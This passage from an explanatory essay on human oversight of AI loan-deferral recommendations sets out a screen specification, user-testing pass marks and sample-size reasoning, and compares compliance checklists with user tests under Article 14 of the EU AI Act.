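| **Recommendation** | "Suggestion: refuse. Nothing takes effect until you decide." | Article 14 of the AI Act | After ten seconds with the screen, 19 of 20 employees can state what it suggests and that they may decide otherwise |
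| **Main factors** | "Employment: stable (March). Hardship notes: none." | Explanation accuracy, from Phillips and colleagues | In at least 95 of 100 past cases, changing the listed factors shifts the score, and no unlisted factor shifts it more |
| **Source clause** | A link to the hardship rule for this type of loan, with its date | The principle of supplying evidence, from Phillips and colleagues | The link leads to the right, current clause in at least 98 of 100 cases, and half of staff can check it within 30 seconds |
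| **Data not considered** | "Any change since March. Ask: has your work or income changed?" | Advice on individual circumstances, from the ICO | Staff ask the question in at least 90% of practice calls |
| **Known limits** | "Personal loans only. No recommendation if the employment entry is over a year old." | Knowledge limits, from Phillips and colleagues | The tool gives no recommendation in any of 50 cases outside these limits |
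| **Override as easy as acceptance** | Two equal buttons, and one short note whichever the employee presses | The draft's clause on overriding, from DIN, and the emissions experiment | Both choices take the same number of clicks, and typical recording times differ by less than five seconds |
| **Log** | The screen as displayed, the caller's answer, the decision, the reason and the tool's version | The question on tracing overrides, from Punzi and colleagues | A reviewer can reconstruct what the employee saw and decided in all of 50 cases, half of them acceptances |

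A screen could pass all seven tests and still fail to help, because staff may understand an explanation and be persuaded by it even when the recommendation is wrong. The specification therefore also needs a test of the decisions staff make.

Suppose the lender randomly gives 30 employees the new screen and another 30 the recommendation alone. Each employee handles 20 practice calls with the same mix of refusals as the override exercise: 12 right, five wrong because of an unrecorded fact and three wrong because of a misapplied rule. The new screen passes if staff who use it catch at least 60% of the wrong refusals, overturn no more than 10% of the right ones and clearly outperform the other group.

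The lender should also set a minimum detection rate for each kind of mistake. Staff who caught all three wrong rules but only two of the five unrecorded facts would pass with an overall detection rate of 62.5%, despite missing three borrowers like the one who lost her job.

Together, the 30 employees with the new screen would see 240 wrong refusals. With a sample that size, a measured rate of 60% could easily reflect a true rate of 54% or 66%. A lender that wants to be reasonably sure of reaching 60% should look for a measured rate of at least 66%, and preferably higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

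The pass mark also depends on the tool's accuracy. Staff who catch 60% of wrong refusals and overturn 10% of right ones have a ratio of 6. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful deferral, they pass with a 90%-accurate tool, which requires a ratio of 1.8. After an upgrade to 98% accuracy, the required ratio is 9.8, and they would fail unless they still caught 60% of wrong refusals while overturning no more than about 6% of right ones. The lender therefore needs to repeat the test and recalculate the pass mark whenever the supplier makes a major change to the model.

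### Paperwork and tests with users

Specifications like this one can easily turn into paperwork. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine a checklist drawn from Article 14, which might record that the overseer knows about automation bias, is adequately trained and has a stop button. The hiring manager who barely glanced at the red candidates could probably have met every item. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

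Paperwork also takes time that a company could spend on testing. A supplier that gave ten minutes to each of the 488 guiding questions would need about 81 hours, and might finish without having watched an employee use the screen. Still, some records are essential. Uber could not show a court what its risk team had contributed, and a lender without a log cannot find out which mistakes its staff missed. Answering the questions before building the screen can also reveal that the design lacks an override button.

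Tests with users measure whether people can catch a system's errors instead of assuming it, as checklists do. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect errors and correct them accurately. The main drawback of these tests is the time they take. At six minutes a call, the test with 60 employees would take 120 hours of their time and another 120 hours from the trainers who play the borrowers. Tests also require people who know how to design and interpret experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

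A test can also make staff look better than they are. They know it contains planted mistakes, they have no callers waiting, and 40% of the refusals in the practice set are wrong, compared with 10% in real work. The lender should compare the results with a random sample of real refusals that staff accepted, and change the planted mistakes for each test so that staff do not learn to recognise them.

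Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing with users when a checklist gives unclear results. This would miss the worst cases, since a company with token reviews and a good compliance department can still produce a clear checklist. It would be safer to choose the method based on how much harm a mistake can do. Drafted replies about late parcels may need only a checklist, while recommendations to refuse a deferral need a user test even when the checklist results are clear.

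Small lenders would find this hardest. A supplier could test its screen with staff from several customers and share the results, but these would not reflect each lender's queues, targets and supervisors. A lender with ten employees could run the 20 calls itself in 40 hours, including the trainers' time. With only 80 wrong refusals, the measured detection rate could be off by about 11 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to confirm that staff catch 60% of them. But if staff caught only 30%, the lender would know that its review was failing.
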